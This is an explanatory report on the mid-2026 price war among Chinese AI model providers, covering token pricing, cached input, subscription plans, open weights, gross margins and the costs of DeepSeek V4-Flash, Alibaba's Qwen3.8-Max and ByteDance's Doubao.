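# China's AI price war of mid-2026 and the pressure on ByteDance's margins

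## What do Chinese AI companies sell, and how do they earn a margin on it?

In China's AI price war of mid-2026, technology companies competed on what they charged for using their large language models, the systems behind chatbots, coding tools and automated office assistants. DeepSeek released a very cheap model, V4-Flash, on 31 July, and Alibaba unveiled its flagship Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August. Days earlier ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had disclosed about $4 billion in annualised AI revenue and reorganised its AI products around business customers. Cheap rivals could reduce what ByteDance keeps of that revenue after paying to run its models. The size of any reduction is hard to establish because ByteDance is private and publishes no margin for its AI business.

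### The companies

ByteDance uses the name Doubao for both its family of models and its consumer assistant. Its cloud unit, Volcano Engine, sells the models to businesses. ByteDance also owns the workplace software Lark, known in China as Feishu. The Doubao assistant is China's most popular AI app. It had 382.3 million monthly users in June 2026, compared with 167.2 million for Alibaba's Qwen, 130 million for DeepSeek and 49.8 million for Tencent's Yuanbao, according to QuestMobile figures in Caixin's *ByteDance Consolidates AI Office Tools Around Doubao* (2026).

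Three of ByteDance's rivals are also large internet groups. Alibaba, best known for online shopping, develops the Qwen models and runs Alibaba Cloud. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, has the Hy models, Yuanbao and an office agent named WorkBuddy. Baidu, the search company, was the first of the big groups to release a chatbot, Ernie Bot, but Fortune (2024) reported that Doubao had overtaken it in monthly users on iPhones by May 2024. Alibaba and Baidu are listed in New York and Hong Kong, and Tencent is listed in Hong Kong.

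The other four are younger and do little besides AI. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and is known for cheap models that anyone can download. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Zhipu makes the GLM models and sells mostly to businesses and programmers. The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* (2026) reports Zhipu's claim that its revenue from selling model access rose sixtyfold in a year. MiniMax makes language models and the video generator Hailuo. Zhipu and MiniMax have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026, so they must publish accounts. DeepSeek and Moonshot, like ByteDance, were still private during the price war.

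### Tokens and what they cost

All of these companies measure use in tokens, the units of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. DeepSeek's *Token 用量计算*, a help page on counting tokens, puts an English character at about 0.3 tokens and a Chinese character at about 0.6. Sellers quote prices per million tokens, which by this estimate is about 3.3 million characters of English or 1.7 million of Chinese. The ratio varies a little between models because they split text differently.

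The amount of text used in each exchange has grown quickly. Li Boxun, chief technology officer of the computing company Infinigence AI, told The Business Times that a typical exchange with an early chatbot ran to a few hundred Chinese characters. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, raised that to about 10,000 tokens, and in 2026 the average passed 50,000. Much of the recent growth comes from agents, programs that let a model work through a job over many steps, using other software as it goes.

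A business usually uses a model through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends text to the provider's servers and gets text back, and the provider charges for both. Input tokens (the text the customer sends) cost less than output tokens (the text the model writes), partly because a model can process a long input all at once but has to produce its output one token at a time. ByteDance launched Doubao 2.1 Pro in June 2026 at 6 yuan (about 90 US cents) per million input tokens and 30 yuan per million output tokens, according to *Seedance 2.5将于7月上线,服务具身智能、工业制造等产业场景* (心月, 2026).

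Providers also charge a third, much lower price for cached input. A model keeps no memory between calls, so in a long conversation the customer's software sends the whole exchange again with every new question. Providers save their earlier work on that text and reuse it. According to DeepSeek's *Context Caching*, if a new request opens with the same text as an earlier one, the system fetches the shared part from disk and computes only the rest. The match has to run from the first token, so an edit near the top of a document makes everything after it count as new. Customers can't rely on getting the lower price every time, because DeepSeek does not guarantee a match and clears unused text within hours or days.

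The discount can be steep. Cached input on Doubao 2.1 Pro costs 1.2 yuan per million tokens, a fifth of the normal input price. For DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, TechNode (2026) gives 0.02 yuan against 1 yuan, or one fiftieth. (Those are off-peak prices. DeepSeek charges double in busy hours, a practice known as peak and off-peak pricing.)

To see how the three prices combine, take a sample request that Alibaba Cloud uses to explain its own billing, in Alibaba Cloud's *Overview* of its plan for teams. At just under 50,000 tokens it is close to Li's average. At Doubao 2.1 Pro's prices the bill would be as follows:

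| Part of the request | Tokens | Yuan per million tokens | Charge in yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 8,349 | 6 | 0.050 |
| Cached input | 40,794 | 1.2 | 0.049 |
| Output | 573 | 30 | 0.017 |
| Total | 49,716 | | 0.116 |

Without the cache, the same request would cost about 0.31 yuan. Most of its tokens are cached, which is typical of agents, and DeepSeek (2026) notes that cached input often makes up a large share of the cost of using agents. Comparing headline input and output prices can therefore mislead. Comparing prices per token can also mislead if one model needs far more tokens than another to do the same work. The cost per task, meaning the price of all the tokens a model uses to complete it, is closer to what customers care about.

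### Paying by the month

The main alternative to paying by the token is a fixed fee. Doubao is still free to consumers for everyday questions, but in June 2026 ByteDance launched a professional version that starts at 68 yuan ($10) a month, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (June 25)* (2026). TechNode (2026) reported in May that the company had tested two more expensive plans, at 200 and 500 yuan, for heavy work such as data analysis and video production.

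Alibaba Cloud's plan for teams has three tiers, which cost 150, 550 and 1,298 yuan per person per month. Each tier includes a quota of credits, and each request uses credits according to the model and the number of tokens. With Qwen3.6-Plus, the sample request above takes about 3.18 credits, so the cheapest tier, with 25,000 credits, covers nearly 7,900 such requests a month. A team that runs out can buy a shared pack of extra credits or wait for the next month.

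When customers pay by the token, revenue rises with cost, but a subscription fee stays fixed while cost rises with every request. The seller therefore earns most from subscribers who hardly use the service and may lose money on those who use their full quota. How well the quota limits that loss depends on whether it counts requests or tokens. Alibaba Cloud's *Coding Plan* (2026) describes an earlier subscription that allowed up to 18,000 requests of any length for $10 a month, and notes that a single complex question might trigger 10 to 20 requests. Credits tied to tokens protect the seller better as requests get longer.

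These plans are meant for people using the models interactively. Alibaba Cloud forbids subscribers to use them in automated scripts or an app's backend, and the comparison site token-plan.pages.dev lists the same rule for Volcano Engine's coding plan, which costs 40 or 200 yuan a month. A company that builds a model into its own product must pay by the token, though large customers can often get a discount. For example, Alibaba Cloud's *Savings plans and resource plans* lists lower rates for customers who commit to a monthly spend.

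AI companies are also packaging their models into office software. ByteDance launched Doubao Work, an agent tied closely to Lark, in August 2026, and Alibaba has merged several workplace tools into Qwen Office. It is unclear whether customers will pay enough for these products, since Chinese companies are less used to paying for software subscriptions than American companies are (Lv, 2026, *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China's Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI*).

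### Open weights, and selling someone else's model

Training a model produces a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it responds. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these numbers for others to download and run, under a licence that may set conditions. Such models are often loosely called open source. The developers of Qwen and DeepSeek publish the weights but not the training data or code, according to 吕 (2026), in *开源“围剿”闭源，中国大模型掀翻硅谷定价逻辑*. ByteDance keeps its main commercial models closed. For instance, the *Seed 2.1 Turbo* page on the comparison site modelcompare.dev describes the cheaper version of Doubao 2.1 as proprietary, so only ByteDance and partners it approves can run it.

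Any company with enough suitable chips can sell access to a model with open weights. Hosting models in a cloud and selling access to them is known as model-as-a-service, or MaaS. Volcano Engine is the largest such business in China's public clouds, with 49.5% of the market, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited by 心月. Hosts also sell other companies' models. Alibaba Cloud's team plan includes models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax alongside its own Qwen, and subscribers can switch between them without signing a new contract.

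A developer that publishes its model's weights can end up competing with other companies that host the same model. Those hosts have no training bill to recover, which leaves them room to charge less than the developer. Doubleword, a hosting company, lists the 31 July version of V4-Flash at $0.09 per million input tokens and $0.18 per million output tokens. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* page showed $0.22 and $0.66 for the same model in early September, even in off-peak hours. The two services are not quite equivalent, because Doubleword mostly handles work that can wait and charges more than DeepSeek for cached input.

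Some developers of open-weight models have started to use their licences to claim a share of hosts' income. Moonshot requires MaaS providers with more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months to sign a separate agreement before they sell Kimi K3, and its share can reach 30%. 吕 reported in August that Alibaba was planning something similar for Qwen3.8-Max, though Alibaba had not commented.

### From price to margin

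The serving cost is what a provider spends on chips, power and operations to answer requests. China's internet groups grew up on businesses such as video apps, where an extra user costs almost nothing, but every exchange with an AI model uses computing power, so more users mean higher costs. The serving cost per token also depends on how busy the servers are, because the provider pays for them even when they are idle.

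Many recent models also reduce computing by using a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model's parameters are used for each token. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters but uses 13 billion of them, less than 5%, per token. The provider still has to hold the whole model in memory, but needs far less computing than it would for a conventional model of the same size.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. For a model sold by the token,

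gross margin = 1 − (serving cost ÷ price),

with both amounts measured per million tokens. The same calculation works for a whole company, with cost of sales in place of serving cost and revenue in place of price. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives revenue of $116.6 million and cost of sales of $95.8 million, so its gross margin was 17.9%. That figure covers its consumer apps as well as its API.

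A price cut lowers the margin only if the serving cost falls by a smaller proportion. When DeepSeek cut its prices in September 2026, it said the new V4.1-Flash was cheaper to run and that it was passing on the savings. If so, DeepSeek could charge customers less without earning a thinner margin. Rivals with less efficient models would not have those savings to offset the cut if they had to match the price.

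A company with a positive gross margin can still lose money, because gross margin leaves out several large costs. For a young developer, the most important is training, which MiniMax counts under research and development. Research and development cost MiniMax $296.9 million in the same six months, about fourteen times its gross profit, and the company lost $358.0 million overall. Capital spending on data centres and chips takes cash at the start, but the expense enters the accounts gradually over the years the equipment is in use. Companies that rent their computing power avoid most of this outlay and pay the owner's charges instead.

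A company's total profit can hide how its AI business is doing. Tencent reported an adjusted operating profit of 75.6 billion yuan for the first quarter of 2026, up 9% on the year. Lv notes that without the revenue and costs of five new AI products, it would have been 84.4 billion yuan, up 17%, so those products reduced profit by 8.8 billion yuan. ByteDance also has a large business outside AI that could cover losses within it, so even a healthy group profit would not reveal its margin on Doubao.

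Young AI businesses often quote annualised revenue, also called ARR or run rate, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. MiniMax's annualised revenue was more than $150 million by February 2026, according to Stock Analysis' *MiniMax Group Earnings Call Transcripts*, but its actual revenue for 2025 was $79 million. Both numbers can be right because sales were growing fast. ByteDance's $4 billion is also annualised. It corresponds to about $330 million in a month, before costs, and would equal a year's sales only if monthly sales stayed at that level.

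## How did the price cutting build up before August 2026?

Chinese AI companies had fought a price war two years earlier, which ByteDance helped to start. In May 2024 it offered business customers a model that could process two million Chinese characters for less than 1 yuan. TechNode (2024) reported that Alibaba Cloud cut its prices by up to 97% days later, to as little as 1 yuan ($0.14) for two million input tokens, and that Baidu announced the same day that two of its Ernie models would be free. Discounts like these are common in China. Fortune noted at the time that Alibaba, Tencent and the online retailer JD were also undercutting each other in ordinary cloud computing.

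DeepSeek set off another round of price cuts in early 2025 with R1, a cheap reasoning model with open weights. R1 pushed other developers to lower their token prices or publish their own weights, according to Sacra's *Quality per Dollar Squeezes MiniMax*. Alibaba released its Qwen3 series that April, and two of the models used the cost-saving mixture-of-experts design, according to Ding (2025) in *Alibaba rolls out latest flagship AI model in post-DeepSeek race*.

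Some later models cost more despite these rounds of cuts. ByteDance's 2024 offer came to at most about 0.8 yuan per million tokens, assuming 0.6 tokens per Chinese character, whereas Doubao 2.1 Pro cost 6 yuan per million input tokens when it came out in June 2026. The newer model can do far more, so the two prices are for different products.

### Rising prices in early 2026

Prices mostly rose in the first months of 2026. Zhipu raised its subscription price by 30% in February, saying it had to invest more in computing power just to maintain its service, according to the magazine The Wire China. On 11 March Tencent Cloud announced that it would end free public testing of several models, and it raised the prices of two Hunyuan 2.0 models by more than 400%. A week later Alibaba Cloud announced increases of 5% to 34% on AI computing services, and Baidu's cloud unit announced increases of about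 5% to 30%, as Caixin's *Alibaba, Tencent Hike Cloud Prices as AI Boom Drives Up Hardware Costs* (2026) reported.

ByteDance raised prices too. The Wire China counted three increases in April alone for Seedance, ByteDance's video generator. The third raised the price of a year's subscription from 2,599 to 3,099 yuan (about $371 to $442).

One cause was the cost of hardware. North American data centres were buying so many memory chips that the price of DDR4, a common type, rose by 1,800% during 2025, according to Sinolink Securities figures cited by Caixin. The price of the newer DDR5 rose by 500%.

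The other cause was demand. Liu, Zheng and colleagues reported in *Tokens Are Becoming New Standard to Measure Tech Firm’s Competitiveness* that Chinese models processed an average of more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, compared with 100 billion at the start of 2024. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, added to the surge by spreading quickly in China around the Lunar New Year. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Wire China that agents can raise the infrastructure cost of each user by 10 to 100 times. He argued that AI companies could not subsidise customers and expect scale to absorb the cost eventually, as ride-hailing and food delivery platforms had done. His argument is probably too strong for a provider with idle servers, but it applies once the servers are full and the provider has to buy or rent more.

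Demand at Zhipu grew despite higher prices. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, said on an earnings call that API prices had risen by about 83% overall in the first quarter while API calls grew by 400%, according to SendTech Times.

### The cuts of May and June

The direction changed in late May. Over the next four weeks six companies lowered a price or brought out a cheaper model:

| Date in 2026 | Seller and model | New price per million tokens (input / output) | Change | Status |
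|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 3 / 6 yuan | Down 75% | Permanent |
| 26 May | Alibaba Qwen3.7-Max | $1.25 / $3.75 | Down 50% | Promotion until 22 June |
| 27 May | Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 3 / 6 yuan | Down by up to 99% across the series | Permanent |
| June | MiniMax-M3 | $0.30 / $1.20 | Down 50% | Launch offer, then permanent |
| 12 June | Tencent Hy-MT2-Pro | 0.5 / 2 yuan | Down 67% / 56% | No end date given |
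| 15 June | ByteDance Seedance 2.0 Mini | 23 yuan for generating video | Half the price of the standard model | New model |

DeepSeek launched its flagship V4-Pro in April at 12 yuan for input and 24 yuan for output, according to SuanNi's *Xiaomi Slashes Token Prices by Up to 99%*. The output price, $3.48 in dollars, was less than an eighth of the $30 OpenAI charged for GPT-5.5. According to Digital Pakistan, DeepSeek said V4-Pro cost up to 12 times as much as the smaller V4-Flash because high-end computing capacity was scarce, and predicted that the price would fall sharply once Huawei shipped its Ascend 950 systems in large numbers in the second half of the year.

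The price fell sooner. DeepSeek introduced a 75% discount on V4-Pro that was due to end on 31 May, and on 22 May it announced that the discount would be permanent (Zhang, *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*). The price of cached input also fell by 75%, to 0.025 yuan. On the dollar price list that DeepSeek then published, V4-Pro cost about three times as much as V4-Flash.

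Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, followed within a week. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5 Series Price Adjustment Announcement* (2026) describes the price cuts as permanent and as large as 99%. Subscribers got five to eight times as much use for the same fee. Xiaomi made the cuts even though Luo Fuli, the head of its model team, had warned in April against blind price wars before companies had found a sustainable business model, according to Caixin's *Xiaomi Slashes AI Model API Prices by 99% to Match DeepSeek* (2026).

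Alibaba's offer was temporary. *Qwen3.7-Max at Half Price* (2026), a notice from Alibaba's coding tool Qoder, gives a closing date of 22 June and adds 100 free calls a day for new users. The discount also covered the API, and LLM Gateway's *Qwen3.7 Max* listed input at $1.25 instead of $2.50. Alibaba Cloud gives the regular price in China as 12 yuan for input and 36 yuan for output, which are four and six times what DeepSeek charged for V4-Pro after its cut.

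MiniMax conceded less than a 50% cut suggests. It launched M3 at half price in an offer due to end on 8 June, according to the reseller APIYI, and later made the discount permanent. MiniMax's *Pay as You Go* page lists the older M2.7 at the same $0.30 for input and $1.20 for output. Customers who moved from M2.7 to M3 therefore got a newer model for the same price per token, and those who bought M3 from MiniMax during the launch offer had never paid the full price. Customers of some other hosts did see M3's price fall. Tencent Cloud halved its own price on 15 June, and CloudBase's *Notice on MiniMax-M3 Model Price Reduction* (2026) announced the same cut from 6 July, lowering the input price from 4.2 to 2.1 yuan.

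Tencent's cut was sharp but covered a minor product. Token Plan's *混元 API* describes Hy-MT2-Pro as a translation model. 智通财经's *Tencent Cloud* (2026) reports reductions of 66.67% for input and 55.56% for output, which imply earlier prices of 1.5 and 4.5 yuan. Tencent Cloud's June price cuts on the DeepSeek V4 models it hosts may have been more important. Zhou's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports that these reached 97.5%. If Tencent Cloud had kept the old prices, it would have risked losing customers for those models to DeepSeek.

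### ByteDance as a price cutter

ByteDance also cut prices in June. It introduced Seedance 2.0 Mini on 15 June, shortly after offering rebates to users of Coze, its agent-building platform (Jiang, *AI for less*, 2026). The standard Seedance 2.0 had cost 46 yuan per million tokens since March. A 15-second video takes about 308,880 tokens (CnTechPost, *ByteDance announces API pricing for AI video model Seedance 2.0*, 2026), so it costs about 14 yuan on the standard model and would cost about 7 yuan on Mini if it used the same number of tokens. ByteDance also halved the rate for editing existing video, to 14 yuan per million tokens on Mini.

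This was a cheaper option rather than a cut to an existing price. Customers who wanted the standard model's quality still paid 46 yuan. ByteDance was well placed to sell two versions because, according to SendTech Times, Seedance had reached about 95% of short-drama makers, one of the main markets for AI video.

ByteDance did not try to match DeepSeek's prices for language models. Doubao 2.1 Pro, launched on 23 June, cost twice as much as V4-Pro for new input, five times as much for output and 48 times as much for cached input. The sample request of just under 50,000 tokens that costs 0.116 yuan on Doubao 2.1 Pro would cost about 0.03 yuan on V4-Pro. ByteDance also offered Doubao 2.1 Turbo at half the price of Pro, but the same request would still cost about twice as much as on V4-Pro. Huanqiu reported that Volcano Engine instead compared Doubao 2.1 Pro with an American model, Anthropic's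 Claude Opus 4.6, and said Doubao's overall cost of use was nearly 80% lower.

### The pricing dilemma

In a July cover story, which The Business Times republished, Caixin described the choice all these companies face. Raising prices protects a company's margin and makes customers use scarce computing power more sparingly, while cutting them encourages use, wins market share and makes customers less likely to leave. The growth in use gives companies reasons to do either. Alibaba Cloud said its token revenue had grown more than fifteenfold since the start of 2026, which gives every seller a reason to want a larger share of the market. Each new customer also needs more computing power than before, because the average exchange has grown about fivefold since reasoning models became common.

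Customers can also pay more after a price cut if their exchanges get longer. If an exchange uses five times as many tokens and the price per token falls by 75%, the customer pays 25% more for it. The seller takes in more money but also has to process the additional tokens, so whether its profit rises depends on how much each token costs to serve.

Making up for a price cut through extra use is difficult. After a 75% cut, a seller needs to sell four times as many tokens to earn the same revenue. Caixin reported that use of MiMo-V2.5-Pro rose by 111% on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access many companies' models, after Xiaomi announced its new prices. That increase would offset a price cut of only about 53%. The comparison is rough because OpenRouter carries only part of Xiaomi's traffic and customers may take months to switch. Xiaomi may also have cared more about gaining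 users than about immediate revenue. Its finance chief said that paying subscribers accounted for only 30% of API use.

Some companies kept prices low but limited how many people could subscribe. The Wire China reported that Alibaba offered programmers up to 90,000 requests a month for about 200 yuan, but released the subscriptions in daily batches that sold out within minutes. This held down the load on its servers without an official price rise.

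### Falling costs and scarce chips

Analysts gave two reasons for the cuts. Bank of America Securities told clients in June that the established Chinese developers' models differed only slightly in capability, so customers had little reason to pay extra for one company's model. Other analysts whom Jiang cites pointed to the falling cost of running the models and expected further cuts.

The first reason is only partly convincing. If customers saw the models as interchangeable, Zhipu could hardly have raised its prices by 83% while its traffic multiplied, and Alibaba could not have gone back to charging several times DeepSeek's price for its flagship. Capability gaps may matter more for some jobs than for others. *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (Li, 2026) describes companies starting to use expensive models for complex tasks and cheap ones for high-volume repetitive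 work. Price competition is likely to be fiercest for the repetitive work.

There is better evidence that the cost of each token was falling. Xiaomi reported that new caching methods had cut the data it moves between different kinds of memory to about a seventh and let it store nearly five times as many tokens for reuse. According to analysts Zhang cites, V4 needs 27% as much computing as its predecessor for very long inputs. Li reports that the bank UBS estimated Chinese providers could earn gross margins of 20% to 40% on their APIs. That estimate came out in late July, after the price cuts, which suggests that providers could still cover their serving costs at the lower prices.

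DeepSeek may have had much more room than that. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that the API business aimed to recover the cost of its equipment within ten months, according to Zhou. If the equipment lasts five years, it would bring in six times its cost, for a gross margin of about 83% before other costs. The Information, a technology news site, reported an actual margin of 82.9% for the first seven months of 2026. But an unnamed industry insider in Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) put DeepSeek's prices close to the cost of electricity alone. Both reports rely on anonymous sources, though the 82.9% figure is consistent with Liang's target. That figure includes months before the May cut, so the margin on V4-Pro at its new price may have been lower.

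Providers were getting more tokens out of each chip, but they were paying more for hardware. Zhang reported in May that high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on, had become more than six times as expensive in six months. In July, The Business Times reported that memory makers had sold most of their capacity for the coming year. A technician told Global Times that chips were getting cheaper, which is hard to reconcile with these reports.

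Efficiency also does not fully explain the timing of DeepSeek's cut, because V4-Pro already had its efficient design when DeepSeek launched it at 12 yuan a month earlier. DeepSeek had blamed the high price on a shortage of computing capacity, so it may have found more. It did not disclose whether extra Huawei chips were the reason for the cut, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* (2026). It may also have accepted a thinner margin to attract developers. Xiaomi's improvements were real, but its new prices matched DeepSeek's exactly, down to 0.025 yuan for cached input, according to lzwjava's *Xiaomi MiMo Price Cut Technical Optimizations* (2026). Two companies with different models and servers would be unlikely to reach the same three prices from costs alone.

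A shortage of computing power would help explain why most of the other cuts were so limited. A provider whose servers are full gains little from lowering prices, because it cannot serve the extra customers. Alibaba's discount lasted four weeks, Tencent's deepest cut to a model of its own was on a translation tool, and ByteDance added a smaller model. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the technology analyst Evans saw a temporary supply crunch and thought that model companies would more likely end up with the thin margins of a commodity business once more data centres opened. Zieminski's *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified*, published before the new rates took effect in August, reported that even DeepSeek planned to charge double during Beijing's working day.

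## What did DeepSeek and Alibaba release, and how cheap was it?

On 31 July DeepSeek released a better version of V4-Flash, the smaller of its two main models, and kept the prices it had charged since April, $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. Three days later Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max, a far larger model that was cheap only compared with the best American models. It cost 12 times as much as V4-Flash for input in China and 18 times as much for output.

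### A better model at an old price

V4-Flash first came out as a preview in April. Apidog's *DeepSeek V4 API pricing* gives launch-day prices of $0.14 and $0.28, and DeepSeek still listed the same prices when the new version arrived. They were not a temporary discount, although DeepSeek raised them in August.

The price of cached input had fallen, however. Super Jarvis's *DeepSeek V4 Price* listed it at $0.028 per million tokens, a fifth of the normal input price. By June it was 0.02 yuan, or about $0.0028, according to token-plan.pages.dev's *DeepSeek API*. In the earlier sample request of just under 50,000 tokens, about 40,800 are cached, so this change alone lowers the bill by about 42%. Customers who run agents therefore got a large price cut on V4-Flash weeks before the new version came out.

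TechNode's *DeepSeek puts V4 Flash API into public beta* (2026) reports that DeepSeek retrained the model for the new version but kept the preview's structure and size. V4-Pro and the models in DeepSeek's own app did not change. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says DeepSeek did not explain how the new training differed from the old.

The gains were largest in agent work. DeepSeek reported a score of 54.4 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, up from 7.3 for the preview. The V4-Pro preview scored 12.8 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 58, according to figures that the hosting company SiliconFlow reproduces.

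Independent tests also found a large improvement. Artificial Analysis (2026), a San Francisco company that compares AI models, gave the new V4-Flash 50 points on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks. The preview had scored 40, and DeepSeek's flagship, V4-Pro, had scored 44. V4-Flash is priced at about a third as much as V4-Pro. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a computer's command line, Artificial Analysis measured 79%, a little below the 82.7% that DeepSeek reported. The new version also used 12% fewer output tokens to complete the index, which made it slightly cheaper at the same price per token.

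V4-Flash answered 37% of questions correctly on a test of factual knowledge, the same share as the preview. When it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 84% of the time instead of declining to answer, down from 96% for the preview. That is still a serious weakness for a business that needs reliable facts and does not supply them in the prompt.

### Why V4-Flash is cheap to run

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes several ways the model saves computing power and memory. The first is the mixture of experts. V4-Flash has 43 layers, each containing 256 specialised blocks of parameters, or "experts", plus one that every token uses. For each token, the model uses six of the 256 in each layer and skips the rest. As a result, it uses 13 billion parameters per token, compared with 37 billion for DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2.

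The second saving concerns long inputs. To produce a new token, a language model uses the earlier ones in a process called attention. It stores a set of numbers for each earlier token to avoid recomputing them. This store, the key-value cache, grows with the length of the text and takes up scarce memory on the AI chips, so a chip holding large caches can serve fewer customers at once.

V4-Flash shrinks the cache by merging tokens, and most of its layers alternate between two methods. The first merges every 4 tokens into one entry, scores the entries for relevance with a quick calculation and uses only the 512 that score highest. The second merges every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all the entries. For a text of 50,000 tokens, the first method produces 12,500 entries and the second about 390. Merging loses detail, so the model also keeps the most recent 128 tokens in full.

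With an input of one million tokens, V4-Flash needs 10% of the computing per token that V3.2 needed and 7% of the cache. Most requests are much shorter, and the savings on them are smaller. For a short question, attention is a small part of the computing, so the saving comes mainly from the experts. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters instead of V3.2's 37 billion, so it needs roughly a third of the computing.

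The compressed cache also helps explain why DeepSeek could charge so little for cached input. The merged entries that it stores on disk for reuse are small. The uncompressed entries for recent tokens would take up about eight times as much space, but DeepSeek can leave them out and recompute them from about the last 5,500 tokens of the shared text, however long that text is.

DeepSeek also stores most of the experts' parameters less precisely, using 4 bits each where 8 or 16 are common. Willison (2026) notes in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* that the whole download is 167 gigabytes. On the hardware available when DeepSeek wrote the report, the 4-bit format saved memory but did not speed up the calculations, because chips handled the 4-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones.

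DeepSeek uses two further techniques to get more tokens out of each chip. The experts are spread over many chips that must exchange data, so DeepSeek splits the work into small batches, and the chips compute one batch while transferring data for the next. In its tests on Nvidia and Huawei chips, overlapping these steps made ordinary use 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as doing them in turn. For the second technique, the July release includes a small extra model that predicts several tokens ahead. V4-Flash checks these predictions all at once, which is faster than generating each token separately.

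These savings are easiest for DeepSeek to achieve. The research firm Gartner warns that businesses need specialised software and chips that support the 4-bit format to get the reported efficiency. DeepSeek has since pursued further savings. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the company's September model, which shares one cache between layers and uses 8 billion parameters per token when processing input and 16 billion when generating output.

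### Alibaba's larger model

Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion of them per token. It accepts up to one million tokens of text, images and video at a time. Alibaba (2026) says that in an internal test the model worked on a software project for 16 days without human help.

At launch, Qwen3.8-Max ranked fifth for text, second for vision and fourth for building web pages on Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It was the highest-ranked Chinese model for text, behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and three versions of Claude Opus, according to the Reuters report *Alibaba unveils its largest AI model yet* (Gulf Times, 2026). Arena rankings show which answers people prefer, so they are a weaker guide to whether a model can finish a long job correctly.

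In China, Alibaba charged 12 yuan per million input tokens for Qwen3.8-Max, 36 yuan for output and 1.5 yuan for cached input, according to 券商中国's *突然大涨，阿里重大发布，港股突现六大利好* (2026). The input and output prices match the regular prices of its predecessor, Qwen3.7-Max, so Alibaba, like DeepSeek, offered Chinese customers a better model without raising the price per token. For customers abroad, The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* reports that Alibaba cut input from $2.50 to $2, output from $7.50 to $6 and cached input from $0.50 to $0.25.

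Those dollar prices are 40% of Anthropic's input price for Claude Opus 5 and 24% of its output price. This comparison makes Qwen3.8-Max look like better value than it is, because Opus 5 is probably the stronger model. A benchmark table that Qwen, Alibaba's model team, published with the weights compares Qwen3.8-Max with the older Opus 4.8. Qwen3.8-Max scores higher on some tests, such as Terminal-Bench 2.1 (86.6 against 84.6), and lower on others, such as the coding test SWE-bench Pro (67.7 against 69.2).

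Qwen3.8-Max also has features that reduce the cost of running it. For each token, each layer uses 10 of 512 experts, plus one shared expert. Three of every four layers keep a running summary of the text instead of a separate entry for every token, so their memory use does not grow with the length of the input. The model still uses about seven times as many parameters per token as V4-Flash.

The gap in price was wider than the gap in size. Qwen3.8-Max uses about twice as many active parameters per token as V4-Pro, the closer match in size, which uses 49 billion. But like its predecessor, Qwen3.8-Max cost four times as much as V4-Pro for input and six times as much for output. Active parameters are only a rough guide to serving cost, since they leave out memory and how busy the servers are. Still, the comparison suggests that Alibaba was charging for the model's quality, or that DeepSeek was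 accepting a thinner margin than Alibaba would.

Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max on 13 August, the first time it had done so for a Max model, as 吕 reports. The licence sets commercial conditions. Unlike the paid version, the free one handles only text, and users can't turn off its reasoning, which adds tokens to every answer. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, another DeepLearning.AI article, notes that few teams can run a model of this size themselves. A compressed form of V4-Flash can run on a single machine with 110 gigabytes of memory, so other hosts are more likely to compete on the price of V4-Flash than on that of Qwen3.8-Max.

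### A month's bill

Suppose a business sends 800 million input tokens in a month and receives 200 million output tokens. On V4-Flash at its July prices, the input costs $112 and the output $56, for a total of $168. In China the same work costs 1,200 yuan. On Qwen3.8-Max it costs 16,800 yuan. The table also shows Doubao 2.1 Pro, ByteDance's main language model, and what happens if three quarters of the input is cached:

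| Model | Without caching (yuan) | With 75% of input cached (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 1,200 | 612 |
| ByteDance Doubao 2.1 Pro | 10,800 | 7,920 |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8-Max | 16,800 | 10,500 |

Caching lowered all three bills, but not by the same proportion. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max cost 14 times as much as DeepSeek's V4-Flash without caching and about 17 times as much with it. ByteDance's model was cheaper than Alibaba's but cost 9 to 13 times as much as DeepSeek's.

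Outside China, the same tokens without caching would cost $2,800 on Qwen3.8-Max and $9,000 on Claude Opus 5. Doubleword charges less than DeepSeek for V4-Flash if the customer can wait up to 24 hours for answers. Its prices of $0.05 for input and $0.09 for output would lower the month's bill to $58.

All these bills assume that every model needs the same number of tokens to do the work, which is rarely true.

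### What one task costs

Artificial Analysis measures each model's cost per task. It runs the model through the benchmarks in its index, counts the input, cached and output tokens, and multiplies each count by the price of that type of token. It then divides the cost by the number of tasks and gives each benchmark the same weight as in the index.

When Artificial Analysis introduced the measure in June, it gave half the weight to three tests of agents. They cover office work (GDPval-AA), the command line (Terminal-Bench) and customer service at a bank (τ³-Bench Banking). The other tests are mostly questions on science, coding and general knowledge.

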